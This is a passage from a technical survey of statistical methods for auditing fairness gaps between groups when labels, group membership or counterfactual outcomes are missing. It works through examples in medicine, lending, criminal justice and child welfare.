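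The ranking of the three metrics follows from the predicted influence values. For positive predictive value, this value is proportional to D_g(x) − PPV_g among selected people and zero for everyone else. If the auditor knows only the decision, D_g equals PPV_g for every selected person, so extra records don't help. They help only if the features separate selected people who are likely to have positive outcomes from those who aren't.

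For the true positive rate, by contrast, even a random score reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the outcome rate, as a calculation in the paper's supplement shows. This happens because the unlabelled records give the share of the group that the rule selects, which removes some of the chance imbalance in the labelled sample. With 25% positive outcomes, the variance falls by 25%, so a gain of that size isn't evidence that the predictions are good.

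The main application audits a model that identifies depression from the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Chart reviews had established the true diagnosis for 416 patients, and another 26,925 had no label. Using the unlabelled records reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by 64% for the true positive rate, 57% for the false positive rate and 9% for negative predictive value.

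| Gap, non-white minus white | Labelled patients only | With unlabelled patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.085 (−0.006 to 0.176) | 0.090 (0.005 to 0.174) |
| Brier score (mean squared error of the predicted probability) | −0.042 (−0.094 to 0.009) | −0.049 (−0.097 to −0.001) |

Both differences favour non-white patients, and both become significant at the 5% level once the unlabelled patients are included. The evidence is weak. Including these patients narrows the accuracy interval by only about 7%, and it also moves the estimates away from zero. The audit tested seven metrics for race alone, and a Bonferroni correction for seven tests would require an estimate 2.69 standard errors from zero. The accuracy gap is about 2.1 standard errors from zero.

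The large gains for the true positive rate also depend on few people. Non-white patients make up 27% of the population and 18% of them have depression, so a random sample of 416 would contain about 20 non-white patients with depression. The regression for non-white patients would be fitted to these 20 and about 90 without depression. Gao and Gronsbell warn that adding more variables to the regression can cause overfitting when the labelled groups are small.

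The supplement reports a second audit, of a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Radiologists had labelled 500 of the images, and another 64,740 had no label. The variance of the estimated gap in true positive rates between the sexes fell by 61%. For the gap in false positive rates, the supplement gives a reduction of 56.3%, but the variance ratio of 1.97 corresponds to 49%.

### Prediction-powered audits

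Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from an existing predictor, such as a language model that reads each file and guesses the outcome. It was developed for averages and regression coefficients. Zou and colleagues extend it to error rates. Their estimate of a true positive rate is

rate from true labels + ω × (rate from predicted labels, everyone − rate from predicted labels, labelled people only).

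The bracket measures how unrepresentative the labelled people are, based on the predictions. The weight ω sets how much the auditor relies on this term, and a weight of zero ignores the predictions. With the best weight, which the auditor can estimate from the data, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of the estimate from the labelled people alone. Gao and Gronsbell's method has no such guarantee when its regression is wrong.

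Prediction-powered inference usually does not reach the efficiency bound. It plugs the predicted label into the influence function and uses the result as the predicted influence value. For a true positive rate, the two are equal only if the predictor gives the exact outcome probability, which Zou and colleagues consider unrealistic. They defend the method as practical because it needs neither an efficient influence function nor a new model, and a conditional mean is hard to estimate well with few labels.

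*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that estimating a mean with missing labels is equivalent to analysing a randomised experiment or a survey sample, with the labelling indicator in the role of treatment or selection. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) improves on basic prediction-powered inference by recalibrating the predictions against the true labels. One of its motivating cases is a generic predictor that fits some demographic groups better than others, which it recalibrates separately within each group. In large samples, the resulting estimate is always at least as precise as one from labels alone, even if the recalibration is inaccurate.

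The correction must be estimated separately for each group. Suppose a predictor overstates the outcome rate by 5 percentage points in group 1 and understates it by 5 points in group 0, and the groups make up 20% and 80% of the population. The predicted gap is then 10 points too high. A single correction from the pooled labelled sample would add 3 points to both groups' rates and leave the error in the gap unchanged.

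A separate correction for each group needs labels from each group, which is a problem when labels are few. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) proposes a way to share information while keeping the corrections separate. Its audit tested whether language models answer the same election question differently when the prompt mentions the user's demographics or politics. Human annotators and, more cheaply, a smaller language model rated how much pairs of answers differed. Each combination of an audited model and two prompt versions was a separate comparison with few human ratings.

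For each comparison, one method uses the human ratings from all the others to learn how cheap ratings relate to human ones. It adjusts the cheap ratings accordingly, then corrects them with the comparison's own human ratings. Because this final correction uses only that comparison's ratings, the intervals remain valid even if the comparisons have little in common. The intervals were substantially narrower when human ratings were scarce. An auditor could apply the same method to many small demographic groups.

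Once the auditor has chosen the best weight, the variance depends on the predictions only through their correlation ρ with the true labels. Shifting or rescaling the predictions doesn't change ρ, so borrowing from other groups helps only if it reveals a nonlinear relationship between predictions and labels. If the predictions differ from the human labels by a constant or a scale factor, the local weight already corrects for the difference.

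Emmenegger and colleagues treat the fixed list of questions as the whole population, which changes the variance. If σ² is the variance of the human ratings, their formula is

σ²(1 − ρ²)(1/n_L − 1/n).

When the questions are a sample from a larger population, the variance is σ²(1 − ρ²)/n_L + σ²ρ²/n. This is σ²/n more than the variance for a fixed list, because it includes the chance variation in which questions were sampled. An auditor can leave out the extra σ²/n when assessing the model on these particular questions, but not when generalising to other questions.

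Shrinkage carries more risk for fairness audits because it can understate the gap between groups. One algorithm in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) computes a prediction-powered estimate for each group and then pulls it towards the average across groups, more strongly for noisier groups. This can reduce the total error over many groups, but it also narrows the differences between them. In the audit of 1,000 people, if the algorithm took the variance between groups to be 0.0025, the value for true rates of 0.6 and 0.7, it would move the estimated true positive rates to about 0.63 and 0.69 and cut the reported gap from 0.10 to about 0.05. An auditor who uses shrinkage to estimate individual groups' rates should still compute the gap from the unshrunk estimates.

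## Audits in which group membership is not recorded

Many institutions know every decision and outcome but not which group each person belongs to, so they can't compute even the difference between two groups' approval rates. US lenders generally can't collect race on applications for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Chen and colleagues note that a lender may invite applicants to report their race, but only to check its own compliance. Mortgages are an exception because a federal disclosure law authorises lenders to collect the information. According to Kallus and colleagues, health plans lack race data on most of their members because collecting it is expensive and many people fear discrimination if they answer.

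### Predicting race from surname and address

When race is not recorded, auditors usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census tables to turn a surname and an address into a probability for each race. With two groups, the odds that a person belongs to group 1 are the population odds multiplied by two ratios: how common the surname is in group 1 relative to group 2, and how common the address is in group 1 relative to group 2. Suppose the groups are the same size, the surname is four times as common in group 1, and members of group 1 are half as likely to live in the neighbourhood. The odds are 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the probability is two thirds.

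Multiplying the ratios is correct only if surname and address are unrelated within each race. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that this condition can fail, since an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. They add that BISG's probabilities are still generally accurate.

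US regulators relied on BISG in a car-loan discrimination case against Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement. The case was controversial, partly because several studies had found that estimates based on BISG exaggerate disparities.

### What the weighted estimator measures

From here on, the features X are the proxies, such as surname and address, and D(x) and π(x) are conditional on them.

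Auditors often assign each person to a group when the probability passes a cutoff, and drop everyone else. In the small population, a cutoff of 0.5 would put everyone with X = 1 in group 1 and report a gap of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, although the true gap is 0.24. The weighted estimator that Chen and colleagues proposed keeps everyone:

sum of π(X)·Y / sum of π(X) − sum of (1 − π(X))·Y / sum of (1 − π(X)).

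*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) extends the weighted estimator to performance measures for AI systems.

The average outcome at proxy values x is D(x), so the weighted estimator converges to the gap between groups in the outcome probability given the proxies. Its bias as an estimate of the raw gap is therefore −E[κ(X)]/(p_1 p_0), the covariance term from the first section.

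The sign of κ determines the direction of the bias. If advantaged applicants are approved more often than disadvantaged applicants in the same neighbourhood, κ is positive and the weighted estimator understates the disparity. If the lender favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood, as in the hypothetical lending policy, the estimator overstates the disparity, giving 0.184 instead of 0.10. Thresholding gives 0.46 for the same policy because it counts disadvantaged applicants in the rich neighbourhood, who have high approval rates, as advantaged.

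Chen and colleagues tested weighting and thresholding on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The records include race, so they could hide it and compare the estimates with the true gaps. Their proxy was the racial composition of each applicant's census tract. Weighting understated the gaps between white and Black or Hispanic applicants, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Thresholding overstated the same gaps, and the error grew with the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. The error was smaller at a low cutoff only because errors in opposite directions happened to offset each other, so a low cutoff may not be more accurate on other data.

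The bias disappears if the proxies include everything that determines the decision. To meet this condition, an auditor of a lending algorithm would need the probability of group membership given every input to the algorithm, such as income and credit history, and surname and address alone don't provide that.

### Two datasets and one influence function

Suppose one dataset has n_Y people with proxies and outcomes, and another has n_G different people with proxies and groups, both drawn from the same population. Nobody has a recorded group and a recorded outcome. The outcome-probability gap doesn't require both, because its influence function splits into parts that the datasets can supply separately. For E[π(X)D(X)], the numerator of the group 1 mean, the split is

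π(x)(y − D(x)) + D(x)(g − π(x)) + (π(x)D(x) − E[π(X)D(X)]).

The outcome dataset supplies the term with y, the group dataset supplies the term with g, and both supply the term that depends only on x. Dividing by the estimated group share and subtracting the group 0 mean gives the parts for the gap, in which c = p_0Ψ_1 + p_1Ψ_0 as before.

| Part of the influence function | Formula | Records that supply it | Variance in the small population |
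|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | α(x)(y − D(x)) | Outcome dataset | 0.3024 |
| Group | (D(x) − c)(g − π(x))/(p_1 p_0) | Group dataset | 0.1024 |
| Proxies | π(x)(D(x) − Ψ_1)/p_1 − (1 − π(x))(D(x) − Ψ_0)/p_0 | Both | 0 |

The variance of an efficient estimate is the sum of the outcome part's variance divided by n_Y, the group part's divided by n_G, and the proxy part's divided by n_Y + n_G. There is no cross term between the outcome and group parts because they come from different people. With 2,000 outcome records, the standard error in the small population is 0.026 if the group dataset has 200 people, 0.014 if it has 2,000 and 0.012 if it is unlimited. Beyond a few thousand group records, only more outcome records would reduce the standard error much further.

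The one-step estimator for group 1 averages π̂(X)(Y − D̂(X)) over the outcome records, adds the average of G·D̂(X) over the group records, and divides by group 1's share of the group records. Its remainder is still the product of the errors in π̂ and D̂. The weighted estimator has no D̂ term to offset errors in π̂. If the fitted π is 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted estimate falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

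An auditor using BISG usually can't apply the correction, because they have census tables of race by place and race by surname but no individual records with all three. Chance errors in these tables matter little, since the census is so large. In simulations, *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that uncertainty in the BISG probabilities generally has little effect on the variance of the estimated disparity. Systematic errors are a bigger concern, and a larger census wouldn't fix them. For example, loan applicants may differ from the residents of their neighbourhoods.

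### The range of gaps that fit the data

The methods above all estimate the outcome-probability gap. Kallus and colleagues prove that two separate datasets generally can't determine the raw gap, even with unlimited records. The only exceptions are populations in which almost every proxy value determines either the group or the outcome.

To see why, let j(x) be the share of people with proxies x who belong to group 1 and have a positive outcome. The datasets give π(x) and D(x), which are the row and column totals of a two-by-two table, but leave one cell free. In the small population at X = 1, 80% of people are in group 1 and 70% have positive outcomes. At most 70% can be both, and at least 50% must be, since 80% and 70% add up to 150%. In general,

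max(0, π(x) + D(x) − 1) ≤ j(x) ≤ min(π(x), D(x)).

The raw gap equals (E[j(X)] − p_1E[Y])/(p_1 p_0), so it is smallest when j is at its lower limit everywhere and largest when j is at its upper limit everywhere.

| Overlap between group 1 and positive outcomes | j(1) | j(0) | Group 1 rate | Group 0 rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Independent given the proxies | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
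| Largest possible | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The true gap can be anywhere from 0 to 0.80, and the weighted estimator gives 0.24 in every case. These bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is the gap in some population that would produce the same two datasets. For the hypothetical lending policy, the bounds run from −0.14 to 0.94, so the data don't determine which group has the advantage.

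The bounds are especially wide for small groups in mixed areas. In a county where 10% of applicants are Black and the lender approves 80% of all applicants, it could have approved every Black applicant or rejected every one.

### Confidence intervals around the bounds

An auditor has to estimate the bounds from samples. The upper limit on E[j(X)] is E[min(π(X), D(X))], and plugging in fitted probabilities brings back the plug-in bias. Kallus and colleagues remove it with the same kind of correction as the one-step estimator:

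1. Fit D̂ on the outcome dataset and π̂ on the group dataset, using cross-fitting.
2. Average min(π̂(X), D̂(X)) over the held-out records from both datasets.
3. Average Y − D̂(X) over the outcome records, counting it as zero wherever D̂ is not the smaller of the two, and add the result.
4. Average G − π̂(X) over the group records, counting it as zero wherever D̂ is the smaller, and add the result.

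The lower limit works the same way, with both corrections applied wherever π̂(x) + D̂(x) − 1 is positive. The confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the lower bound on the gap to 1.96 standard errors above the upper bound. In large samples, it contains the whole range of possible gaps at least 95% of the time.

The proof requires the errors in both models to shrink fast enough, typically faster than n^(−1/4), and few people to have proxy values for which π(x) and D(x) are nearly equal. The second condition is needed because the minimum of the two functions has a kink where they are equal. Poorly fitted models tend to make the range too wide. After the corrections, the upper limit averages D(x) where D̂ was smaller and π(x) elsewhere. Choosing the larger function by mistake can only raise this average, and a wrong choice for the lower limit can only reduce that limit.

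With 2,000 outcome records from the small population and π known, each bound on the gap has a standard error of 0.020, and the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.84. With 200,000 records, the interval would still be about 0.80 wide.

The published variance formulas leave out the chance error in the estimated group shares. This error is of the same order as the rest unless the group dataset is much larger than the outcome dataset. When π is known, the estimated shares also depend on who is in the outcome dataset. In this example, the formula for known π gives 0.024 instead of 0.020, so the interval is slightly too wide. A bootstrap that recomputes the shares would avoid this problem.

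### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues applied the bounds to mortgage approvals among white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. They used a random 0.1% of the records, 14,903 applications, as the outcome dataset and all the records as the group dataset. The proxies were county, income, or both.

For each race compared with the rest, the range of possible gaps contained the true value, but every 95% interval also contained zero. The intervals were wide because the data did not link race to approval, and sampling error added little. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the range. None of the proxies helped much in predicting approval.

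They also assumed that the racial make-up of approved applicants, and of rejected ones, changes gradually with income. They set the permitted rate of change as low as the data allowed, which is the strongest version of the assumption. With income as the only proxy, the approval rate for white applicants was then higher than the rate for Black applicants or about the same. It remained unclear how large any advantage was, and whether white applicants were approved more or less often than Asian and Pacific Islander applicants.

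The other study concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Kallus and colleagues used 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients from a dataset of 5,700, all with a best dose established by doctors, and randomly split them into an outcome half and a group half. The algorithm predicted each patient's dose by linear regression and recommended a high dose if the prediction exceeded 35 mg a week. The audit compared true positive rates, the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommended one.

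With two genes as proxies, the bounds on the gap between Asian patients and the rest were entirely below zero, so the algorithm missed a larger share of the Asian patients who needed a high dose. Adding current medications as proxies also showed a higher rate for Black patients than for the rest, at the 95% level. The gap between white and Black patients remained unresolved with both sets of proxies. The bounds are narrower than in the mortgage study because the genes predict both race and dose, and the algorithm uses them.

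The narrowest bounds in the warfarin study may be too narrow, because Kallus and colleagues estimated the probabilities as simple averages within each combination of proxy values, without cross-fitting. If many combinations of genes and medications contain only a few patients, the averages will often be 0 or 1 by chance, which makes the proxies look more informative than they are.

### Using surnames to identify the gap

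An extra assumption can replace the range with a single estimate. McCartan and colleagues assume that surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. Two surnames are then enough to find both groups' rates. Suppose that in one neighbourhood 90% of the people with one surname belong to group 1 and 67% of them have positive outcomes. For another surname the figures are 30% and 49%. The groups' rates r_1 and r_0 must satisfy

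0.9r_1 + 0.1r_0 = 0.67 and 0.3r_1 + 0.7r_0 = 0.49,

so r_1 is 0.70, r_0 is 0.40 and the gap is 0.30. If the surnames are equally common, the weighted estimator gives 0.11.

Real data contain thousands of surnames, and solving the equations by least squares can give rates below 0 or above 1. McCartan and colleagues' method, BIRDiE, uses a Bayesian model that keeps the rates in range and shares information between places. They tested it on North Carolina's voter file, which records race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points and BIRDiE gave 48.5, so BIRDiE's bias was 80% smaller.

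The assumption fails if decision-makers discriminate by name, or if surnames indicate differences within a racial category, such as country of origin among Asian Americans. Weighting makes the opposite assumption, that race has no connection with the outcome once the proxies are known. It suits decisions made by a manager who reads paper applications and sees names and addresses but not race. The methods almost never agree, so the auditor has to choose between them based on how the institution makes decisions.

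Better predictions of race don't remove the need to choose. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), which aims to improve these predictions, cites earlier research showing that a proxy model's accuracy is only weakly related to the quality of the disparity estimates made with it.

### Recording group membership for some people

Institutions can often learn the group membership of a small subset of people through a survey or by matching records. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use such a subset to narrow the range. They compute both the weighted estimate and the slope from a regression of the outcome on π(X). The weighted estimate is too low if group and outcome covary positively among people with the same π. The slope is too high if π and the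 outcome covary positively within groups. If both covariances are positive, which auditors can check in the subset, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

In the small population, the regression slope is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, so the range shrinks from 0–0.80 to 0.24–0.67. If the covariances have opposite signs, the method gives no range. For the hypothetical lending policy, the weighted estimate is 0.184 and the slope is 1.15, both above the true gap of 0.10. On voter records, Elzayn and colleagues obtained bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods. Part of that improvement comes from the extra data, because some of the earlier methods use no recorded groups.

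If the subset is a random sample, the auditor can estimate the gap directly, using the formula for missing outcomes with the group as the missing label. In the small population, 500 people with recorded groups give a 95% margin of ±0.085 on their own. Adding the proxies and outcomes of very many other people reduces the margin to ±0.070. Even the 500 people alone are much more informative than unlimited data without recorded groups, which only bound the gap between 0 and 0.80.

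However, people who answer a voluntary survey are not a random sample. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that in some settings the chance of a missing label depends on the group itself. If response depends only on group, each group's rate among respondents is still unbiased, and so is the difference between the rates. The estimator that also uses nonrespondents' records is biased, because it assumes that response is unrelated to group among people with the same proxies and outcome. If response also depends on the outcome, the difference among respondents can be biased too. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group 1, and 50% of the approved applicants answer the survey but only 30% of the rejected ones do. The group's approval rate among respondents would then be 71%.

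## Gaps adjusted for covariates and gaps in counterfactual outcomes

A committee that favours group 1 applicants over group 0 applicants with identical files can still have an outcome-probability gap of zero. To measure that favouritism, an auditor compares the two groups' outcome rates among people with the same features and averages the difference over everyone. With D_g(x) again the outcome probability at features x within group g, the covariate-adjusted gap is

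E[E(Y | G=1, X) − E(Y | G=0, X)] = E[D_1(X) − D_0(X)].

In the hypothetical lending policy, the lender favours disadvantaged applicants by 10 percentage points within each neighbourhood, so the adjusted gap is −0.10. The raw gap is 0.10 and the outcome-probability gap is 0.184.

### The influence function divides by π(x)

The adjusted gap is linear in the regression of Y on group and features, and it contains no group shares, so the general formula for such estimands applies directly. The weight is g/π(x) − (1 − g)/(1 − π(x)), because averaging G/π(X) times any function of group and features gives that function's average with everyone's group set to 1. The efficient influence function is

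D_1(x) − D_0(x) − (adjusted gap) + g(y − D_1(x))/π(x) − (1 − g)(y − D_0(x))/(1 − π(x)).

Its variance is

Var(D_1(X) − D_0(X)) + E[D_1(X)(1 − D_1(X))/π(X) + D_0(X)(1 − D_0(X))/(1 − π(X))].

In the small population, the groups have the same outcome rate at each feature value, so the adjusted gap is 0. Its bound is 0.21/0.8 + 0.21/0.2 = 1.3125, more than three times the bound of 0.4048 for the outcome-probability gap.

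The variance is large because only one person in five at X = 1 belongs to group 0, so each of them has to represent five people. If the groups overlapped less, each would represent more. The table keeps D at 0.7 and 0.3 and changes only how strongly the feature predicts group.

| π at X = 1 and X = 0 | Largest weight | Bound, adjusted gap | Bound, outcome-probability gap | Standard error of adjusted gap, n = 2,000 |
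|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 5 | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 20 | 4.42 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 100 | 21.2 | 0.81 | 0.103 |

Poor overlap also magnifies errors in the fitted models. The remainder for the group 1 mean is E[(π̂ − π)(D̂_1 − D_1)/π̂]. If the true π is 0.02 and the fitted value is 0.01, the estimator applies twice the correction it should.

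An auditor can reduce both problems by estimating a differently weighted average of the within-feature differences. Since κ(x) equals π(x)(1 − π(x))(D_1(x) − D_0(x)), the ratio E[κ(X)]/E[π(X)(1 − π(X))] is such an average, and it gives little weight to features that nearly determine group. Suppose π is 0.99 for a tenth of the population and 0.5 for the rest, the outcome variance is 0.21 everywhere, and the groups have equal outcome rates at the same features. The bound for the ordinary adjusted gap is then 2.88, with 74% of it coming from that tenth, while the bound for the reweighted gap is 0.93. However, the reweighted gap mostly describes people whose features are common in both groups, and an audit report should make that clear.

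### Is the adjusted gap a causal effect?

The same formula gives the average effect of a medical treatment if the features include everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Whether it can also give the effect of race or sex is controversial. Yu and Elwert (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, note that it is hard to define an intervention on an attribute nobody can change, an objection they trace to Rubin and Holland. Without such an intervention, the effect may not be well defined.

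Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) also argue, in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, that a child-welfare worker has to respond to the danger a child is in now. The danger the child would face after a lifetime as a member of another race should not affect the worker's decision, even if someone could estimate it.

The legal question in discrimination cases is causal. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) cites a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court, according to which these cases depend on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and nothing else had changed. Researchers can answer a version of this question experimentally by changing the name on a résumé. This measures the effect of the race that an employer perceives, which is narrower than the effect of race over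 a lifetime.

Other researchers define the effect through a causal diagram. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, splits a difference in survival between groups into a direct part, a part that passes through variables that group affects, and a part due to background variables that are merely associated with group. Plečko gives zip code as an example of a background variable, but the résumé audit described below treats address as something that group affects. In the lending example, treating neighbourhood as a background variable means adjusting for it, which gives an effect of −0.10. Treating it as something that group affects means leaving it out of the adjustment, which gives 0.10. We can't tell from the data which diagram is right, so anyone who reports a causal effect of group has to defend the diagram they used.

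A descriptive reading of the adjusted gap avoids the dispute. Yu and Elwert point out that researchers who doubt the causal assumptions for a treatment can report the same number as an "average controlled difference". For groups, this is the average difference in outcome rates between members of the two groups who share the listed features. The estimate and confidence interval are the same under either reading, and an audit rarely needs the causal claim.

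Zhang and Miao's group also offers a way to measure unfairness without imagining a change of race. They assume that each person has a deserved decision, which is unrelated to group among people with the same relevant features, and they measure how often actual decisions differ from deserved ones. If neighbourhood were the only relevant feature in the lending example, at least 3% of decisions would have to differ from the deserved ones, because the smaller group in each neighbourhood makes up 30% of the applicants and its approval rate is 10 points away from the other group's.

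### Outcomes that the decision changes or hides

An error rate for a risk tool compares its predictions with what happened. But detention prevents most reoffending, so a detained defendant's record looks like that of a safe person. The relevant outcome is whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. This is less contentious than a counterfactual about race, since the judge could have released the defendant.

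Let T be 1 if the institution intervened and 0 if it did not, and let Y⁰ be the outcome without intervention. Mishler and colleagues define the counterfactual false positive rate in group g as P(h=1 | Y⁰=0, G=g), the share flagged as high risk among people who would have been fine without intervention. The counterfactual false negative rate is P(h=0 | Y⁰=1, G=g).

Their tutoring example shows how much ordinary error rates can mislead. A school district gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who would otherwise fail and to 40% of the majority students who would otherwise fail. A predictor of recorded failure has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies separation. Suppose tutoring prevents failure for 80% of the tutored students who would fail without it. These students are recorded as successes, so the predictor misses most of them.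 As a result, it flags only 46% of the minority students who need a tutor, compared with 58% of the majority students who need one.

The estimator uses a corrected outcome for each person, which statisticians call a pseudo-outcome. Let μ_0(x, g) be the outcome probability among people without intervention, and e(x, g) the probability of no intervention. The pseudo-outcome is

Ỹ = μ_0(X, G) + ((1 − T)/e(X, G)) · (Y − μ_0(X, G)).

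It has the same form as the corrected label for outcomes that are missing because they were not labelled, with release taking the place of labelling. The estimated false positive rate is the sum of 1 − Ỹ over the group's flagged members, divided by the same sum over all its members.

The influence function is the ordinary one with Ỹ in place of Y:

1(G=g)(1 − Ỹ)(h − cFPR_g)/P(Y⁰=0, G=g),

where cFPR_g is the counterfactual false positive rate. For the false negative rate, Ỹ replaces 1 − Ỹ, 1 − h replaces h, and the denominator becomes P(Y⁰=1, G=g). The published formula for that rate has h where 1 − h belongs, so an auditor who copied it would get the wrong standard error.

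The method requires that the recorded features capture everything that influenced both the decision and Y⁰, and that everyone had some chance of avoiding the intervention. Mishler and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the estimates are asymptotically normal and reach the efficiency bound if the product of the errors in μ̂_0 and ê shrinks faster than 1/√n.

The same approach covers lenders that learn about repayment only from approved applicants. Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *FADE*, observe that such selective labels are essentially the same problem. The estimator works only where applicants with the same features were sometimes approved and sometimes rejected, which never happens when a lender follows a strict cutoff.

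Auditors can also assess the accuracy of predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, apply the same correction to the squared error between a model's prediction and the outcome under a chosen treatment policy. The resulting estimate is valid even if the model is bad. The correction can also use more features than the model, so an auditor can adjust for detailed records that the model doesn't use.

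### Tests on simulated, criminal justice and child-welfare data

Mishler and colleagues also use their estimates to repair a tool. Their method randomly changes the tool's flags, with probabilities that depend only on a person's group and original flag. It chooses the four probabilities to minimise prediction errors while keeping both counterfactual gaps within set limits.

The experiment consisted of 500 simulations at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 20,000. Excess unfairness shrank at the rate 1/√n with pseudo-outcomes and more slowly with plug-in estimates. These results agree with the theory but don't test any learning method, because the nuisance estimates were the true functions plus artificial noise.

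In another simulation, completely removing both gaps raised the error rate of the best possible predictor from 0.24 to 0.34. That is about 40% more mistakes, though the paper describes the increase as modest.

The main application uses records on 5,278 Black and white defendants scored by COMPAS. The data don't show who was released before trial, so Mishler and colleagues treated anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released. The table here gives the gaps as Black minus white. The published table appears to have its two rows of gaps swapped, so the order here follows the group rates.

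| Counterfactual rate | Black | White | Gap (95% interval) | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | −0.03 |
| False negative | 0.30 | 0.53 | −0.24 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −0.05 |

The adjustment, with both gaps limited to 0.05, changed 9% of the flags and raised the error rate from 0.36 to 0.39. It reduced the false positive gap mostly by flagging more white defendants, whose false positive rate rose from 0.24 to 0.42, while the rate for Black defendants fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. Mishler and colleagues call the analysis illustrative. The data included only sex, age band, number of prior crimes and severity of the charge, and a judge at a bail hearing knows much more.

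Their second dataset has over 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the intervention is an investigation. They removed the roughly 20% of calls whose estimated chance of investigation exceeded 0.99, because any such call that was not investigated would have a weight above 100. Keeping these calls made little difference to the results, and a risk tool is of little use when an investigation is nearly certain. For the remaining calls, the gap was −0.02 ± 0.01 in false positives and 0.09 ± 0.08 in false negatives.

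### Bounds when some reasons for the decision are unrecorded

If the records omit something that influenced both the decision and the outcome, the pseudo-outcome is biased. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) handles this with data from before the intervention existed. The paper studies who receives a new drug among patients who would die without it. Data from before the drug's release give the baseline risk m(x), the probability that an untreated patient with features x dies. Data from after the release give the treatment rate r(x).

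No record shows what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so the limits from the audit with group and outcome in separate datasets apply again, with r(x) and m(x) in place of π(x) and D(x). The share of people at x who were treated and would have died untreated is at most the minimum of r(x) and m(x). Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. Only 10 patients would survive untreated, so at least 40 of the 50 treated patients must be among the 90 in need. The treatment rate among those in need is therefore between 40/90 and 50/90, or 44% and 56%.

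The estimator for the upper limit applies a one-step correction to each half of the minimum:

1. Using cross-fitting, fit m̂ on patients from before the release, r̂ on patients from afterwards, and ŝ(x), the share of records at features x that come from before.
2. Add up min(r̂(X), m̂(X)) over the earlier patients.
3. Wherever m̂ is smaller, add the earlier patients' residuals, Y − m̂(X).
4. Wherever r̂ is smaller, add the later patients' residuals, T − r̂(X), multiplied by ŝ(X)/(1 − ŝ(X)) so that they represent the earlier population.
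5. Divide the total by the number of earlier patients who died.

The lower limit works similarly. As with the bounds for unrecorded groups, the intervals are valid only if r(x) and m(x) are nearly equal for few people. The remainder includes the product of the errors in r̂ and ŝ.

Byun and colleagues applied this to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, using data on eligible outpatients from a US database of about 7.1 million confirmed cases. Without further assumptions the bounds were uninformative, because so few of these patients would die untreated that doctors could have treated all of those few or none of them.

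They then limited the influence of unrecorded factors by assuming that, among patients with the same recorded features, the treatment rates of those who would die untreated and those who would survive differ by at most a factor of γ. The treatment rate among those who would die untreated then lies between r/(m + γ(1 − m)) and r/(m + (1 − m)/γ). When deaths are rare, this range is close to r/γ to γr.

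The intervals showed a lower treatment rate for Black patients than for white patients for γ up to 1.11, and a lower rate than for Asian patients for γ up to 1.21. As a benchmark, Byun and colleagues estimated that diabetes, which raises the risk of severe COVID-19, changed a patient's chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that an unrecorded factor would need to affect treatment more than diabetes does to explain the gaps.

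For the comparison with white patients, 1.11 is only slightly above 1.09. Patients who would die differ from other patients in many ways, and the combined effect on treatment could easily exceed that of diabetes alone. The method also assumes that untreated risk, given the recorded features, was the same before and after Paxlovid's release. The drug reached US patients in December 2021, while the Omicron variant was replacing Delta. Because deaths are rare, a uniform change in risk would hardly move the bounds, but a change in which patients were at risk could move them more.

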